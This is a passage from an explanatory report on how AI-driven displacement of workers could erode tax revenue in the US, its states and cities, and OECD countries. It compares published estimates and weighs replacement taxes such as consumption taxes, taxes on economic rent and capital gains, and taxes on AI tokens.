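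In that scenario, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year. Axios reports that federal revenue in 2030 hardly changes with slow AI growth. The CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, ten times the gain from rapid growth.

Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, gives a higher figure for a later year, $1 trillion a year of new net revenue by 2036 in an optimistic scenario. It too warns that income and payroll taxes may not grow as quickly if owners of capital get most of the gains.

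### How far would the labor share have to fall?

In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (May 2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes shifting taxes from labor to capital, calculates how far labor's share of income would have to fall before the government collected less money than it does now.

ITIF starts with a labor share of 57 percent and tax revenue of $4.7 trillion. With normal economic growth, revenue rises to $4.9 trillion a year later. For revenue to drop below its starting level, the labor share would have to fall to about 52 percent within that year. For revenue to stay below that level for ten years, the share would have to keep falling to roughly 21 percent. ITIF calls this borderline implausible because, by its figures, the labor share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year over the last 73 years.

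The calculation is simple enough to redo. ITIF taxes labor income at 17 percent, and total tax revenue in its model is also about 17 percent of GDP. When these two rates are equal, revenue falls below its starting level once the labor share has dropped by more than

1 − 1/(1 + g)ⁿ

where g is the yearly growth of GDP and n is the number of years. Growth of about 4.4 percent fits ITIF's figures. The formula then gives a drop of about 4 points after one year and 35 points after ten, which takes the labor share from 57 to about 22 percent.

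However, the 4.4 percent growth rate includes inflation, which makes the test very easy to pass, because a government that collects the same number of dollars in ten years can buy much less with them. With real growth of 2 percent a year, a fall in the labor share to about 39 percent would be enough to make revenue buy less after ten years than it does now. A government whose costs grow with the economy would run short of money much sooner. In ITIF's model, a fall in the labor share from 57 to 52 percent costs the government about 5 percent of its revenue every year, even if total revenue in dollars keeps rising.

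ITIF's estimate seems to contain two errors that nearly cancel. Its 17 percent tax rate is too low for highly paid work, because the government takes about 30 percent of what the analyst costs her employer. But ITIF also counts no tax on the profits that replace the lost wages, which overstates the loss. If the government loses 30 cents of tax on a dollar of pay and collects 15 cents when that dollar becomes profit, its net loss is 15 cents, close to ITIF's 17.

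AI that reduces the labor share would probably also speed up growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Unemployment among cognitive workers approaches 20 percent and the labor share drops by 15 points, to 45 percent, but GDP grows by 15 percent a year. By ITIF's formula, the labor share could fall 16 points over four years of ordinary growth without reducing revenue in dollars, so a 15-point drop would not reduce it either. With the faster growth, revenue would rise a lot.

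ITIF is therefore probably right that federal revenue will not collapse in dollar terms while the economy grows. It is still unclear whether revenue would keep up with promised spending, or what would happen if AI replaced workers without much growth.

### Whose jobs disappear?

Dynan and colleagues leave the displaced workers' own taxes out of their estimate. In the scenario where owners of capital get all the gains, some existing pay also becomes profit as companies replace workers with machines. Dynan and colleagues suggest that this might have little effect on revenue, because low-paid workers may pay an average income tax rate close to or below the rate on capital. That is true of the call-center agent but not of the lawyer, whose average rate is higher than the rate on capital.

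RAND assumes that AI affects the best-paid workers most. The evidence so far fits Dynan and colleagues' assumption better, since the jobs that have disappeared are mostly those of young people, who earn little. Dynan and colleagues also cite research finding that workers in the occupations most exposed to AI can generally move to other work more easily, and that many of the exposed workers who would struggle to do so have clerical or administrative jobs. But this evidence covers past AI systems and the start of a change in hiring. A company that can replace its junior analysts this year may be able to replace its senior analysts in three years.

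Yale's figures imply federal revenue of about $6.5 trillion in 2030 without an AI boom. If taxes on pay are two thirds of that and a tenth of all pay disappears, the government loses roughly $440 billion. If it recovers 58 percent of this from corporate profits, as in the analyst's case, it still loses about $180 billion, nearly as much as the $216 billion that Yale expects it to gain from rapid growth. This loss could add to the effects in Yale's model or overlap with them, since the model's fall in the labor share may already partly reflect lost jobs.

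Most displaced workers eventually find another job, but it often pays less. Dynan and colleagues describe a study of American telephone operators, whom mechanical switching began to replace about a century ago. Ten years after a local exchange switched over, its former operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working. In places that lost factories to Chinese competition in the 2000s, employment generally recovered, but almost entirely because new people took jobs there. A government can tax whoever fills a job, so its revenue can recover even if the displaced workers' earnings never do.

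Displaced workers also cost the government money. An earlier Yale model, from May 2026, projects that debt would stay at about 100 percent of GDP in 2035 if AI raised productivity without reducing employment. If many people instead left the labor force and each received about $5,500 a year in assistance, debt would reach about 108 percent, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). Dynan and colleagues do not estimate the extra spending on benefits for people who lose their jobs, so their third and fourth scenarios are probably too optimistic.

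### How heavily does the government tax AI profits?

The scenario in which capital takes all the gains has twice as much growth as the others, yet debt falls by 49 percentage points of GDP, the same as when the top fifth earns the extra income partly as pay. This is entirely because Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only 15 percent of AI's capital income in tax. They calculate that if it taxed the extra income at the top fifth's average rate of 25.9 percent, debt would fall by 94 points, to below its present share of GDP.

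1. Some AI investments will earn just enough to be worth making. The CBO estimates that the tax on such investments is about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings. Dynan and colleagues use 10 percent as a rough average.
2. The rest of the income will come from existing assets and from unusually high profits. Companies pay 21 percent on this. Shareholders then pay about 9 percent on what is left, a third of the usual rate, because they can put off tax on gains and their heirs can escape much of it. Together this makes 1 − (0.91 × 0.79), or 28 percent.
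3. They assume that AI's capital income is half of each kind, which gives 19 percent.
4. They reduce 19 percent to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

The second step gives 28 percent, higher than the 25.9 percent the economists use for the top fifth. If AI companies made mostly monopoly profits, the government would collect about as much per dollar as it does from the top fifth today, and the debt would fall by something like 94 points. If competition left AI companies with only normal returns, the rate would be 10 percent, and a straight line between the economists' two results suggests that the debt would fall by only about 30 points. Leaving out the allowance for evasion would give about 65. The 49 is therefore a midpoint in a wide range. The equal split in the third step matters more than anything else in the calculation, and the economists give no evidence for it.

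RAND concludes that the corporate rate would need to double because Price and Suresh compare the corporate tax alone with the tax on pay, whereas the 28 percent from Dynan and colleagues includes the tax on shareholders. The 25.9 percent is an average for households that already receive a lot of lightly taxed capital income. The rate on the best salaries is higher, about 35 percent of what the senior lawyer costs her employer, so the government would still lose money if monopoly profits replaced her pay.

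Gordon and Patel conclude from the gap between 49 and 94 that the debt depends more on how the country taxes capital in general than on whether it taxes AI. The Yale results support this, since the gain in revenue halves when income shifts to capital. In May, Fortune reported, the Budget Lab warned that AI's productivity gains could even reduce federal revenue because capital is lightly taxed. The shift to capital in its July scenarios is too small to cause that.

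### When the savings turn into lower prices

A government can also lose revenue when AI makes everyone better off. If AI companies sell at cost and their customers compete fiercely, analysis that used to cost $150,000 a year sells for about $30,000. People can buy as much of it as before, but the income the government used to tax is gone.

Price and Suresh warn that a broad fall in prices could reduce GDP in dollars, and federal revenue with it, even if the country produced as much as before. The government's debts would not shrink to match. If prices fell 5 percent and output stayed the same, federal debt would rise from 101 to about 106 percent of GDP without any new borrowing. ITIF's model leaves out this risk because it assumes that GDP in dollars keeps growing at its past rate.

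Services can get cheaper without prices falling overall. If companies save money on reports and spend it on new offices, construction firms and their workers earn more, and the government taxes that income instead. The Federal Reserve can also cut interest rates to keep total spending growing. The government also buys a lot of analysis, so some of its costs would fall.

The danger is greatest if people who have lost well-paid work cut their spending while companies cut their prices. Falling spending and falling prices could then reinforce each other, and interest rates can only fall so far. Price and Suresh recommend that the government be ready to support total spending with monetary or fiscal policy, but cautiously, because fiscal support adds to the debt.

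## Which states, cities and countries are most exposed?

The most exposed governments are those that rely heavily on taxing wages, cannot borrow for long and have little claim on the profits of AI companies. Places that tax ordinary salaries and have no AI industry may be in more danger than California and New York City. Those two get most of the attention because a small number of very well-paid residents pay a large part of their income taxes, but many of those residents earn more when AI companies do well.

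### Budgets that have to balance

Nearly every American state must balance its operating budget, which pays for things like schools, health care and police, under its constitution or laws. State law has held New York City to a similar rule since its fiscal crisis in the 1970s. Some states only require legislators to pass a balanced budget, while others forbid carrying a deficit into the next year. Most states can still borrow for roads and buildings.

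When revenue falls, states have to cut spending or raise taxes much sooner than the federal government does, although they can often delay doing so for a year or two. California planned to withdraw $7.1 billion from its rainy day fund in 2025–26, according to the *Revenue Estimates* in the May Revision, the governor's updated budget forecast. It also suspended some business tax breaks from 2024 through 2026.

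A bigger shock would exhaust such measures. *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), from California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, estimates that a stock market crash in 2027 would lead to annual deficits of more than $30 billion. Reserves and borrowing could not cover that much, so the state would almost certainly need large, lasting spending cuts or tax increases within a couple of years.

Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, reports that California's budget shortfall could reach $15 billion a year by 2028–29, even without an AI bust. Gabe Petek, head of the Legislative Analyst's Office, said closing it would mean undoing essentially every expansion of state services since 2019–20, including health coverage for undocumented adults. The alternative is a new tax bigger than the existing 10 to 12 percent rates on top earners. If AI had put many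 Californians out of work by then, the state would be cutting services when more people needed them.

### The top 1 percent

Income tax provides nearly 60 percent of the revenue in California's General Fund, which pays for most state services. The top 1 percent of earners paid about 45 percent of that tax on average over the 20 years to 2023, according to the Governor's Budget Summary's *Revenue Estimates*. In New York City, where income tax is the second-largest tax after property tax, the top 1 percent paid 43 percent of it in 2016, according to the Empire Center's *NYC's high income tax habit*. *Highlights from IBO's Updated Tables on New York City Residents' Income* (Ferri, 2026) has newer figures for city residents with incomes of at least $1 million, who make up slightly less than 1 percent of filers.

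| Year | California: income tax paid by the top 1 percent | New York City: income tax owed by filers with $1 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50% | 48% |
| 2022 | 39% | 39% |
| 2023 | 37% | 37% |

The two shares fell together because rich people in both places get much of their income from selling stocks and other assets, and they made far larger gains in 2021 than in the next two years. California's top 1 percent owed 40 percent less tax in 2022 than in 2021, while the state's economy was flat.

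New York City charges almost the same rate on every dollar above about $60,000, while California's rates rise to 13.3 percent. The $150,000 analyst would pay about $5,400 a year in city income tax in New York, or about $10,000 in state income tax in California. Someone with an income of $10 million would pay the city about $390,000, or California about $1.3 million. One such person therefore pays as much as about 70 analysts in New York City and 130 in California. AI that replaced ordinary professionals would do more damage to the city's income tax revenue, while California's is more exposed to anything that hurts the very rich.

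### Revenue from AI companies' shares

California's technology companies often pay employees partly in shares. Suppose an engineer is promised shares in batches over four years. Each batch is taxed as ordinary pay, at its market value on the day she receives it. If the share price has tripled since then promise was made, the state collects at least three times as much tax on the batch, even if her salary has not changed. If the price has halved, the state loses at least half the tax, even though she still has her job.

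Tax withheld on stock pay rose from more than 6 percent of California's income tax withholding in 2022 to about 10 percent in 2025, according to CalMatters (2026). It has now reached about 13 percent, or $14 billion a year, from just ten companies. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026) attributes nearly 40 percent of the growth in withholding so far in 2026 to this stock pay. Withholding provides about 70 percent of the state's income tax, so tax on stock pay at these ten companies provides roughly 5 percent of General Fund revenue. These figures exclude Anthropic, whose stock market listing brought the state about $1 billion in one-time withholding in November.

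California's Legislative Analyst's Office does not think this money is safe. In *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025), it warned against betting that enthusiasm for AI would last, and a year later it wrote that the boom looked like a speculative bubble. But these warnings are mainly about AI disappointing investors, which is almost the opposite of AI replacing professionals. If AI companies took over a lot of well-paid work and charged well for it, their shares would probably rise, and California would recover some of the lost tax from their employees and investors.

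Something like this may already be happening in California. In December 2025, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office found that employment was flat and total pay was growing by only about 2 percent a year, yet income tax withholding was growing by about 8 percent, even excluding stock pay at the big technology companies. The analysts could not fully explain the gap but suspected that the stock market was contributing.

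California would be in the most trouble if AI were useful but cheap. Competition could push AI prices down so far that the companies' shares fell, while employers everywhere used the technology to replace staff. The state would then lose tax revenue from both salaries and shares.

In May, the office of New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, gave probabilities for five AI scenarios, based on forecasts by Moody's Analytics and its own work. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Mark Levine Issues First-of-Its-Kind Report on AI's Potential Impact* (2026) puts the chance that AI helps the city at 50 percent. It gives a 25 percent chance that the AI investment boom fizzles out and a 25 percent chance that AI displaces workers faster than new jobs appear, including 5 percent for a severe shock to office work. A bust would hurt the city even though most AI companies are elsewhere because,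 as Levine put it in City & State (2026), Wall Street is "financing the AI boom".

New York City Comptroller Mark Levine wants the city to hold reserves equal to 16 percent of its tax revenue, or $13.55 billion. It now has $7.2 billion, or 8.5 percent, according to "New York City Aims to Build Up Reserves" in *Chief Investment Officer*. Levine's office based the target on past recessions, after which revenue recovered. A reserve of that size would therefore help more in an AI bust than in a permanent fall in professional pay, when it would only give the city time to decide what to cut.

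### Wages in one state, profits in another

States generally tax a person's pay where she lives or works, but most tax a company's profit based on where its customers are. When a company uses AI to cut its payroll and keeps the savings as profit, some of the tax base moves to other states.

If the analyst works in California and AI replaces her, her employer's profit rises by about $131,500 a year, including the payroll tax it saves. California's corporate tax rate is 8.84 percent, so taxing the whole amount would bring in about $11,600, more than the $10,000 she used to pay. But a company that sells evenly across the American economy makes only about 14 percent of its sales in California, so the state collects about $1,600. The rest of the profit is taxable elsewhere or not at all.

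States with many offices that serve customers across the country lose the most tax revenue when office workers are displaced. Texas and Florida, which don't tax wages, lose the least directly, though their sales taxes would bring in less if displaced workers spent less.

Some cities are more exposed than New York. Columbus, Ohio, taxes pay and business profits at 2.5 percent but does not tax dividends or capital gains. It would lose $3,750 a year if a local employer replaced a $150,000 analyst with AI, and it would gain nothing directly if residents' AI shares rose. Columbus has few of the $10 million earners whose tax payments make New York's budget volatile, so its revenue looks steadier, but it depends more on ordinary salaries.

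### Empty offices and full data centers

Most American local governments rely mainly on property tax, which can keep coming in after the jobs in a building are gone. Office leases often run for ten years or more, and the owner owes the tax even if the offices are empty. But assessors eventually take lower rents into account.

An office building's value can fall by a larger percentage than its rent. Suppose a building brings in $10 million a year in rent and costs $4 million to run. If investors want a return of 8 percent, the remaining $6 million makes the building worth $75 million. If tenants then replace staff and give up space, cutting rent by 20 percent to $8 million while running costs stay the same, only $4 million is left and the value falls by a third, to $50 million. Many local governments set the property tax rate to raise the amount they need, so homeowners may see higher bills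 before the budget runs short.

AI is both reducing and adding to demand for offices in Manhattan. CRE Daily's *New York AI Warning Raises Stakes for Office Market* describes pressure on industries that use a lot of office space, while OpenAI and Anthropic are leasing offices there. This offset depends on AI companies continuing to lease in Manhattan.

Companies owe property tax on their buildings and, in many states, on their equipment, so data centers can pay a great deal of it. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, the accounting professor Bret Bogenschneider mistakenly counts property tax among the taxes that governments would lose because only humans pay them.

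The usual example is Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers. Bunn and Muresianu (2026) point out in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* that the county reduced residents' tax burden in 2025 partly because of data center revenue. Virginia counties can tax the servers as well as the buildings, so every new rack adds to the county's tax base. But servers lose value within a few years, and the revenue would shrink quickly if companies stopped replacing them.

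Few other places benefit, because data centers cluster where there is cheap land, a strong electricity supply and good network connections, and one cluster can serve offices across the country. If a New York bank replaces its analysts with AI running in Loudoun County, Virginia, the county collects the property tax and New York office buildings lose tenants.

### Countries that buy AI from abroad

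This separation is greater between countries, because a government usually cannot tax the profits of a foreign company that sells to its citizens from abroad.

The tax revenue a country loses when AI replaces a worker depends on the price of the AI. Suppose an analyst earns $150,000 in a country with a 25 percent corporate tax and no AI companies of its own. If her employer replaces her with a $30,000 system, it saves $120,000 and pays $30,000 more in corporate tax. If a foreign monopoly charges $140,000 for the system, the employer saves only $10,000 and pays $2,500 more. RAND's scenarios suggest that the monopoly price would help the United States, because the profits would be taxable there. A country that imports its AI would collect more tax if competition between suppliers kept prices low.

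Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulate an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. They assume that AI profits go mainly to foreign companies and that the country taxes labor more heavily than capital. Across six scenarios, total tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15 percent lower. After paying for modest support for displaced workers, the government could be as much as 28 percent worse off. The scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and a country with its own AI industry could do much better.

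Exposure also depends on what a country already taxes. Income tax and social insurance contributions bring in about half of tax revenue in the average OECD country, and consumption taxes bring in about 30 percent. In Germany and the United States, counting all levels of government, income tax and contributions bring in closer to two thirds. Germany gets more of this from contributions, which apply only to pay, so it has less protection than a country that relies more on income tax, which also applies to dividends. Denmark relies heavily on income tax and collects almost nothing in separate social contributions. Chile gets about half its revenue from consumption taxes and less than a fifth from income tax and contributions. Its budget is safer partly because workers pay into private pension accounts, which leaves the workers with the risk.

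A value-added tax (VAT), which most of these countries charge on consumer spending, protects revenue because it applies whether people spend wages, dividends or savings. If AI makes some services cheaper and customers spend the savings on other things, those purchases are taxed too. But VAT raises little when a company buys AI, because businesses can usually deduct the VAT on their purchases, and it raises nothing from shareholders who live and spend abroad.

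In Britain, income tax and national insurance (a social security contribution) made up 42 percent of tax revenue in 2024–25. Transformer suggests that 20 percent unemployment could remove about a fifth of this, or roughly 8 percent of all tax revenue. That estimate is a little high if the lost jobs pay average wages, since the 20 percent includes people who are already unemployed, but too low if the lost jobs are mostly well paid.

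Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, compare OECD countries by how much extra economic growth each would need to pay for higher unemployment. They multiply the rise in unemployment by the public spending each extra percentage point requires, and assume revenue grows in line with GDP. France, Belgium and Finland are among the most sensitive because they support unemployed people generously. Belgium and Finland also had relatively high deficits before the pandemic.

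The ranking is more useful than the amounts. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues estimate that Australia could absorb a rise in unemployment of 12.5 percentage points with only 0.25 points of extra growth a year. But paying that many people benefits worth a tenth of average output per worker would cost about 1.25 percent of GDP. The extra growth would add less than 0.1 percent of GDP to tax revenue in the first year and less than 1 percent after ten years. Their method also leaves out the tax lost when income moves from wages to profits, which is the main risk for countries that rely on social contributions.

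Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues add that small, open economies would find it harder to raise taxes on AI profits, because companies can move their profits or leave. These countries also tend to pay more to borrow. Belgium can run a deficit for longer than California, but it must still convince investors that it will eventually collect enough tax to repay them.

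## What could replace taxes on wages?

The most developed proposal for replacing wage taxes combines a tax on what people spend with a heavier tax on unusually high profits. American politicians have mostly proposed other measures, such as charges on AI use or a public stake in AI companies.

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) argues for taxing spending by describing two future stages. In stage 1, AI does more and more of the work, but people still own the AI and consume most of what the economy produces. In stage 2, AI systems also use a growing share of that output, for example by building data centers and power plants for themselves, leaving less for people. The best tax on wages, spending or capital differs between the stages.

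In *The future of tax policy*, a shorter article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) disclose that Korinek held an unpaid position on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis. He has since joined Anthropic's economic research team, on leave from the University of Virginia. Their advice not to tax computing hardware for now suits AI companies, but it follows from a standard result in tax theory from 1971. They would also tax monopoly profits heavily, which AI companies would not welcome.

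### The most a wage tax can raise

A higher tax on wages takes more of each dollar people earn, but it also leads them to work less. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the rate that brings in the most money. In their model, capital's share of income is α and labor's share is 1 − α. With a tax rate t, the government collects t × (1 − α) of the economy's output. Hours worked are proportional to (1 − t)^ε, where ε measures how strongly people react to the tax. Output falls when hours fall, but only in proportion to labor's share, so revenue is proportional to

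t × (1 − t)^(ε(1 − α))

This is largest when t = 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)). At that rate, revenue as a share of output is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

As capital's share approaches 1, the top of this fraction approaches zero and the bottom approaches 1, so the most a wage tax can raise also approaches zero. The table shows the results if ε is 0.5, which means a 10 percent cut in take-home pay per hour reduces hours worked by about 5 percent.

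| Labor's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

Federal, state and local governments in the United States collect about 25 percent of GDP in tax. With these numbers, no wage tax, however high, could raise that much once labor's share fell below about 29 percent. Today's labor share is far above that, so this limit would matter only in the distant future. The formula gives revenue as a share of output, not in dollars. If AI made the economy ten times larger, 9.5 percent of it would be almost as much as today's GDP. Governments would run short of money only if their costs grew with the economy, as the cost of supporting people without wages probably would.

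### Why tax spending?

A tax on spending, like a VAT, protects revenue because it taxes the money saved by replacing the $150,000 analyst, no matter who spends it. This holds even if competition turns all the savings into lower prices.

Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant tax on consumption is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. If the consumption tax is 25 percent, the equivalent rate on both is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20 percent. With that tax, $100,000 buys only $80,000 worth of goods, whether it comes from savings or wages. As wages disappear, the tax on existing wealth remains.

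A tax on spending also does not reduce the reward for saving. Suppose a person can spend $1,000 now or invest it for 30 years at 5 percent and have about $4,300. A 25 percent consumption tax reduces what she can buy by a fifth in either case, so waiting is as worthwhile as before. A 30 percent tax on the yearly return does not affect the $1,000 if she spends it now, but it reduces the $4,300 to about $2,800. She then has a reason to save less, which leaves companies with less money to invest.

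A consumption tax would need a high rate if it were the only tax. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a rate of about 37.5 percent could replace all American taxes, compared with about 31 percent for a flat tax on personal income. A smaller tax could replace part of the revenue. Since consumption is about two thirds of GDP, a 5 percent tax on all of it would raise about 3.3 percent of GDP, roughly a fifth of what the federal government collects now. Actual consumption taxes raise less because legislators usually exempt things like rent and medical care.

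The usual objection to consumption taxes is that they take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. With a 10 percent tax, a family that spends its whole income of $50,000 pays $5,000. An investor who makes $5 million and spends $500,000 pays $50,000, which is 1 percent of his income. Korinek and Lockwood answer this objection by combining the tax with an equal payment to everyone. A payment of $5,000 per household would fully refund the family's tax and leave the investor paying a net $45,000. The government could also tax each person's income minus savings at rates that rise with spending.

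That doesn't fully deal with the investor, who may keep reinvesting for decades. Retirees, who already paid income tax on their wages, would be taxed again when they spent their savings. Very high rates would also push people to deal in cash and do more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood accept that such problems limit how high a consumption tax can go, and would then tax ordinary returns on capital as a second-best way to share wealth.

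### Profits above the normal return

The normal return is the profit investors need to make an investment, given its risk. Economic rent is any profit above that. Suppose a data center costs $100 million and investors need 8 percent a year. If it earns $30 million a year, $8 million is the normal return and $22 million is rent. A 50 percent tax on the rent leaves investors with $19 million, so they still build it. But if competition has pushed earnings down to $8 million, a 50 percent tax on the whole profit leaves $4 million, which is less than investors need, so they don't build it.

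Taxing rent does not reduce investment, at least in principle. Korinek and Lockwood expect such taxes to become more valuable as capital's share of income grows. The sources of rent they mention include land, radio spectrum, datasets that no one can copy, and monopoly profits in AI.

Economic rent is hard to identify in practice. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of ten AI startups. Nine fail, and the tenth pays back $110 million. The tenth looks like a highly profitable monopoly, but the investor made only 10 percent overall. A heavy tax on that one success, with no refund for the failures, would have turned the overall gain into a loss.

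In theory, a tax on everything an investment earns would not discourage investment if companies could deduct the full cost immediately and could not deduct interest. With a 21 percent tax, the government in effect pays 21 percent of the cost and takes 21 percent of the earnings, so an investment that was just worth making before the tax is still just worth making. For this to work, the government must also share losses by sending money to companies that fail, which legislators rarely like.

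### When AI systems own the capital

Both remaining tax bases can fail in stage 2. If AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest what they earn, there is little pay to tax and people spend little. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital itself, and they compare choosing the rate to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree.

In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly harvest rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. Suppose the AI systems' capital grows by 20 percent a year before any harvest, so $100 becomes $120 in the first year. A 4 percent harvest then takes $4.80 and leaves $115.20, while an 11 percent harvest takes $13.20 and leaves $106.80. The capital therefore grows by about 15 percent a year under the smaller harvest and about 7 percent under the larger one. After about 13 years, the smaller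 harvest yields more every year.

The 4 percent rate is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If people care less about extra consumption once they are rich, the model's best rate for the same example is about 11 percent. The model also assumes that AI systems keep investing the same share of their resources whatever the tax.

Korinek and Lockwood would hold off on this tax while people still own the AI and will eventually spend what it earns, because a consumption tax can reach that money without discouraging investment. Taxing computing hardware now, they write, "would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". But they also point out that stage 2 could arrive without independent machines, if a few people who already have everything they want own the AI industry and reinvest nearly all its profits. That seems much closer to today's economy than a company run by AI, and it is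 a reason to design the tax long before anyone needs it.

### Higher taxes on profits and capital gains

*How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) sets out options for Congress, including the taxes on profits and capital gains that progressives were proposing long before the AI boom. All three work for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group that favors higher taxes on corporations and the wealthy.

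Shareholders owe tax on capital gains only when they sell, which leaves a large gap in the tax. Suppose an AI company founder's shares rise in value from $10 million to $100 million. If she sells, she owes up to 23.8 percent of the $90 million gain, or about $21 million. If she keeps the shares until she dies, her heirs can sell them and owe nothing on that gain. Senator Ron Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax would charge the very rich each year on the rise in value of shares they could easily sell. Other proposals would tax gains at the same rates as wages and end most of the exemption at death.

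Corporate tax currently collects little from the AI boom. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. He adds that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Microsoft's effective tax rate was 2.4 percent and Amazon's was 1.4 percent, compared with the official rate of 21 percent. Some of this tax is only delayed, since a company that deducts the full cost of a data center this year cannot deduct it again later, but the delay is long if the company keeps building.

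Heavier taxes on AI's capital income could raise a lot of revenue. In Dynan and colleagues' estimates, they nearly doubled the fall in federal debt.

The main objection is that these taxes also fall on the normal return, and so discourage investment. Part of the reply comes from Korinek and Lockwood's own model. If a government can't tell rent from the normal return and has to tax both at one rate, the best rate is higher than it would be without any rent, and higher still when a few people own most of the assets that earn rent. Wamhoff and colleagues concede that an annual tax on unsold shares faces technical and legal challenges, and they recommend a stronger corporate tax as a backup, including limits on moving profits to low-tax countries.

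OpenAI has endorsed part of this agenda. Fortune quotes its April 2026 policy paper as suggesting "higher taxes on capital gains at the top, corporate income", measures aimed at lasting AI profits, and taxes on automated labor. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also wants wage-linked incentives for companies that keep and train their workers. OpenAI makes no profit, so a higher corporate tax would cost it little today, but its investors would pay the tax on capital gains.

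### Does the tax code favor machines?

Many economists think American tax law encourages companies to automate even when a person could do the job more cheaply. The best-known version of this argument is a 2020 Brookings paper by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, which Ramzanali cites for the point that the law taxes capital more lightly than labor. The remedy is to make hiring cheaper, mainly by cutting payroll taxes.

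When AI and a worker cost nearly the same, a payroll tax can lead an employer to choose AI even if it costs more before tax. A call-center agent on $35,000 costs her employer about $37,700 a year, including its half of the payroll tax. If an AI system could do the job for $36,000, the employer would buy it and save $1,700. Without the payroll tax, the agent would cost $1,000 less than the AI system and keep her job.

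Muresianu, of the Tax Foundation, denies that the tax code favors automation, because companies can deduct all pay immediately but have historically had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. Wamhoff and colleagues argue that the code does favor it. In their example, a company spends $500,000 over ten years on either a machine or an employee's wages. The 2025 tax law lets the company deduct the machine's full price in the first year, but it can deduct the wages only as it pays them.

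With a 21 percent tax rate and 5 percent interest, deducting the machine early is worth about $20,000. That advantage disappears if the company pays cash, because it then deducts the money when it spends it, as it does with wages. Muresianu is therefore roughly right about equipment bought with cash, and Wamhoff and colleagues are right about equipment bought on credit, especially as the company can also deduct the interest. Neither example includes payroll taxes, which come to $76,500 on $500,000 of wages. Those taxes are worth about $62,000 today, about three times the advantage from early deduction.

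Workers earn Social Security benefits by paying the payroll tax, so it isn't purely a penalty on hiring. Halving it would cut federal revenue by about 18 percent, which the government would have to make up elsewhere. With no payroll tax, the analyst's employer would still choose a $30,000 system over her $150,000 salary.

### Taxes on tokens, chips and data centers

The government could also close the gap by taxing AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan proposes a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text or other data that AI models process and suppliers bill for. The tax would start low and rise gradually. He would pair it with a tax credit for training workers. A company could use a third of the credit for each year the worker stays employed, at that company or elsewhere.

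A 5 percent tax on the $36,000 call-center system would raise its price to $37,800, just above the cost of the agent. The same tax would raise the price of the analyst's replacement from $30,000 to $31,500. The employer would still replace her, and the government would collect $1,500. The government loses about $20,000 a year when AI replaces her. Because the employer would deduct the tax from its taxable profit, the rate would have to be about 85 percent to make up for that loss. As AI gets cheaper, a tax at a given rate would raise less from each job it replaces.

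The revenue from a tax on AI sales would depend on how much AI companies sell. If total American pay fell by a tenth, the federal government might lose about $180 billion a year, even after taxing the extra profits. Replacing that with a 10 percent tax on AI sales would require $1.8 trillion in sales a year.

Rep. Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the bill would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rate would rise with unemployment. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. A company that runs a freely downloadable model itself would pay the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce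 costs.

Critics doubt that a tax on tokens is workable. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that each AI company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt produces different counts on ChatGPT and Claude, and a company could change its definition to lower its tax. Taxing revenue, as Casar's bill also does, largely avoids this problem. But a revenue tax is harder to apply if a company like Google adds AI to a product people already pay for, or if a company builds AI for its own use.

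Another drawback of taxing businesses is that the tax can pile up. If a law firm pays the tax on its research tool, and the tool's maker paid it on the underlying model, clients pay it more than once. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax AI only when consumers buy it, as a VAT does. Muresianu lists them among the supporters of taxes on tokens and robots, which is misleading, because for now they would exempt business use of tokens and oppose taxing robots. But taxing only consumers would do nothing for the call-center agent, because companies buy the AI that replaces her.

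Korinek does see a case for taxing business use. He and Joseph Stiglitz argue that taxing technology that replaces workers can steer companies toward inventing tools that make workers more productive. Such a tax is useful when sharing the gains afterward is costly or politically difficult, but it stops working once labor has lost most of its value.

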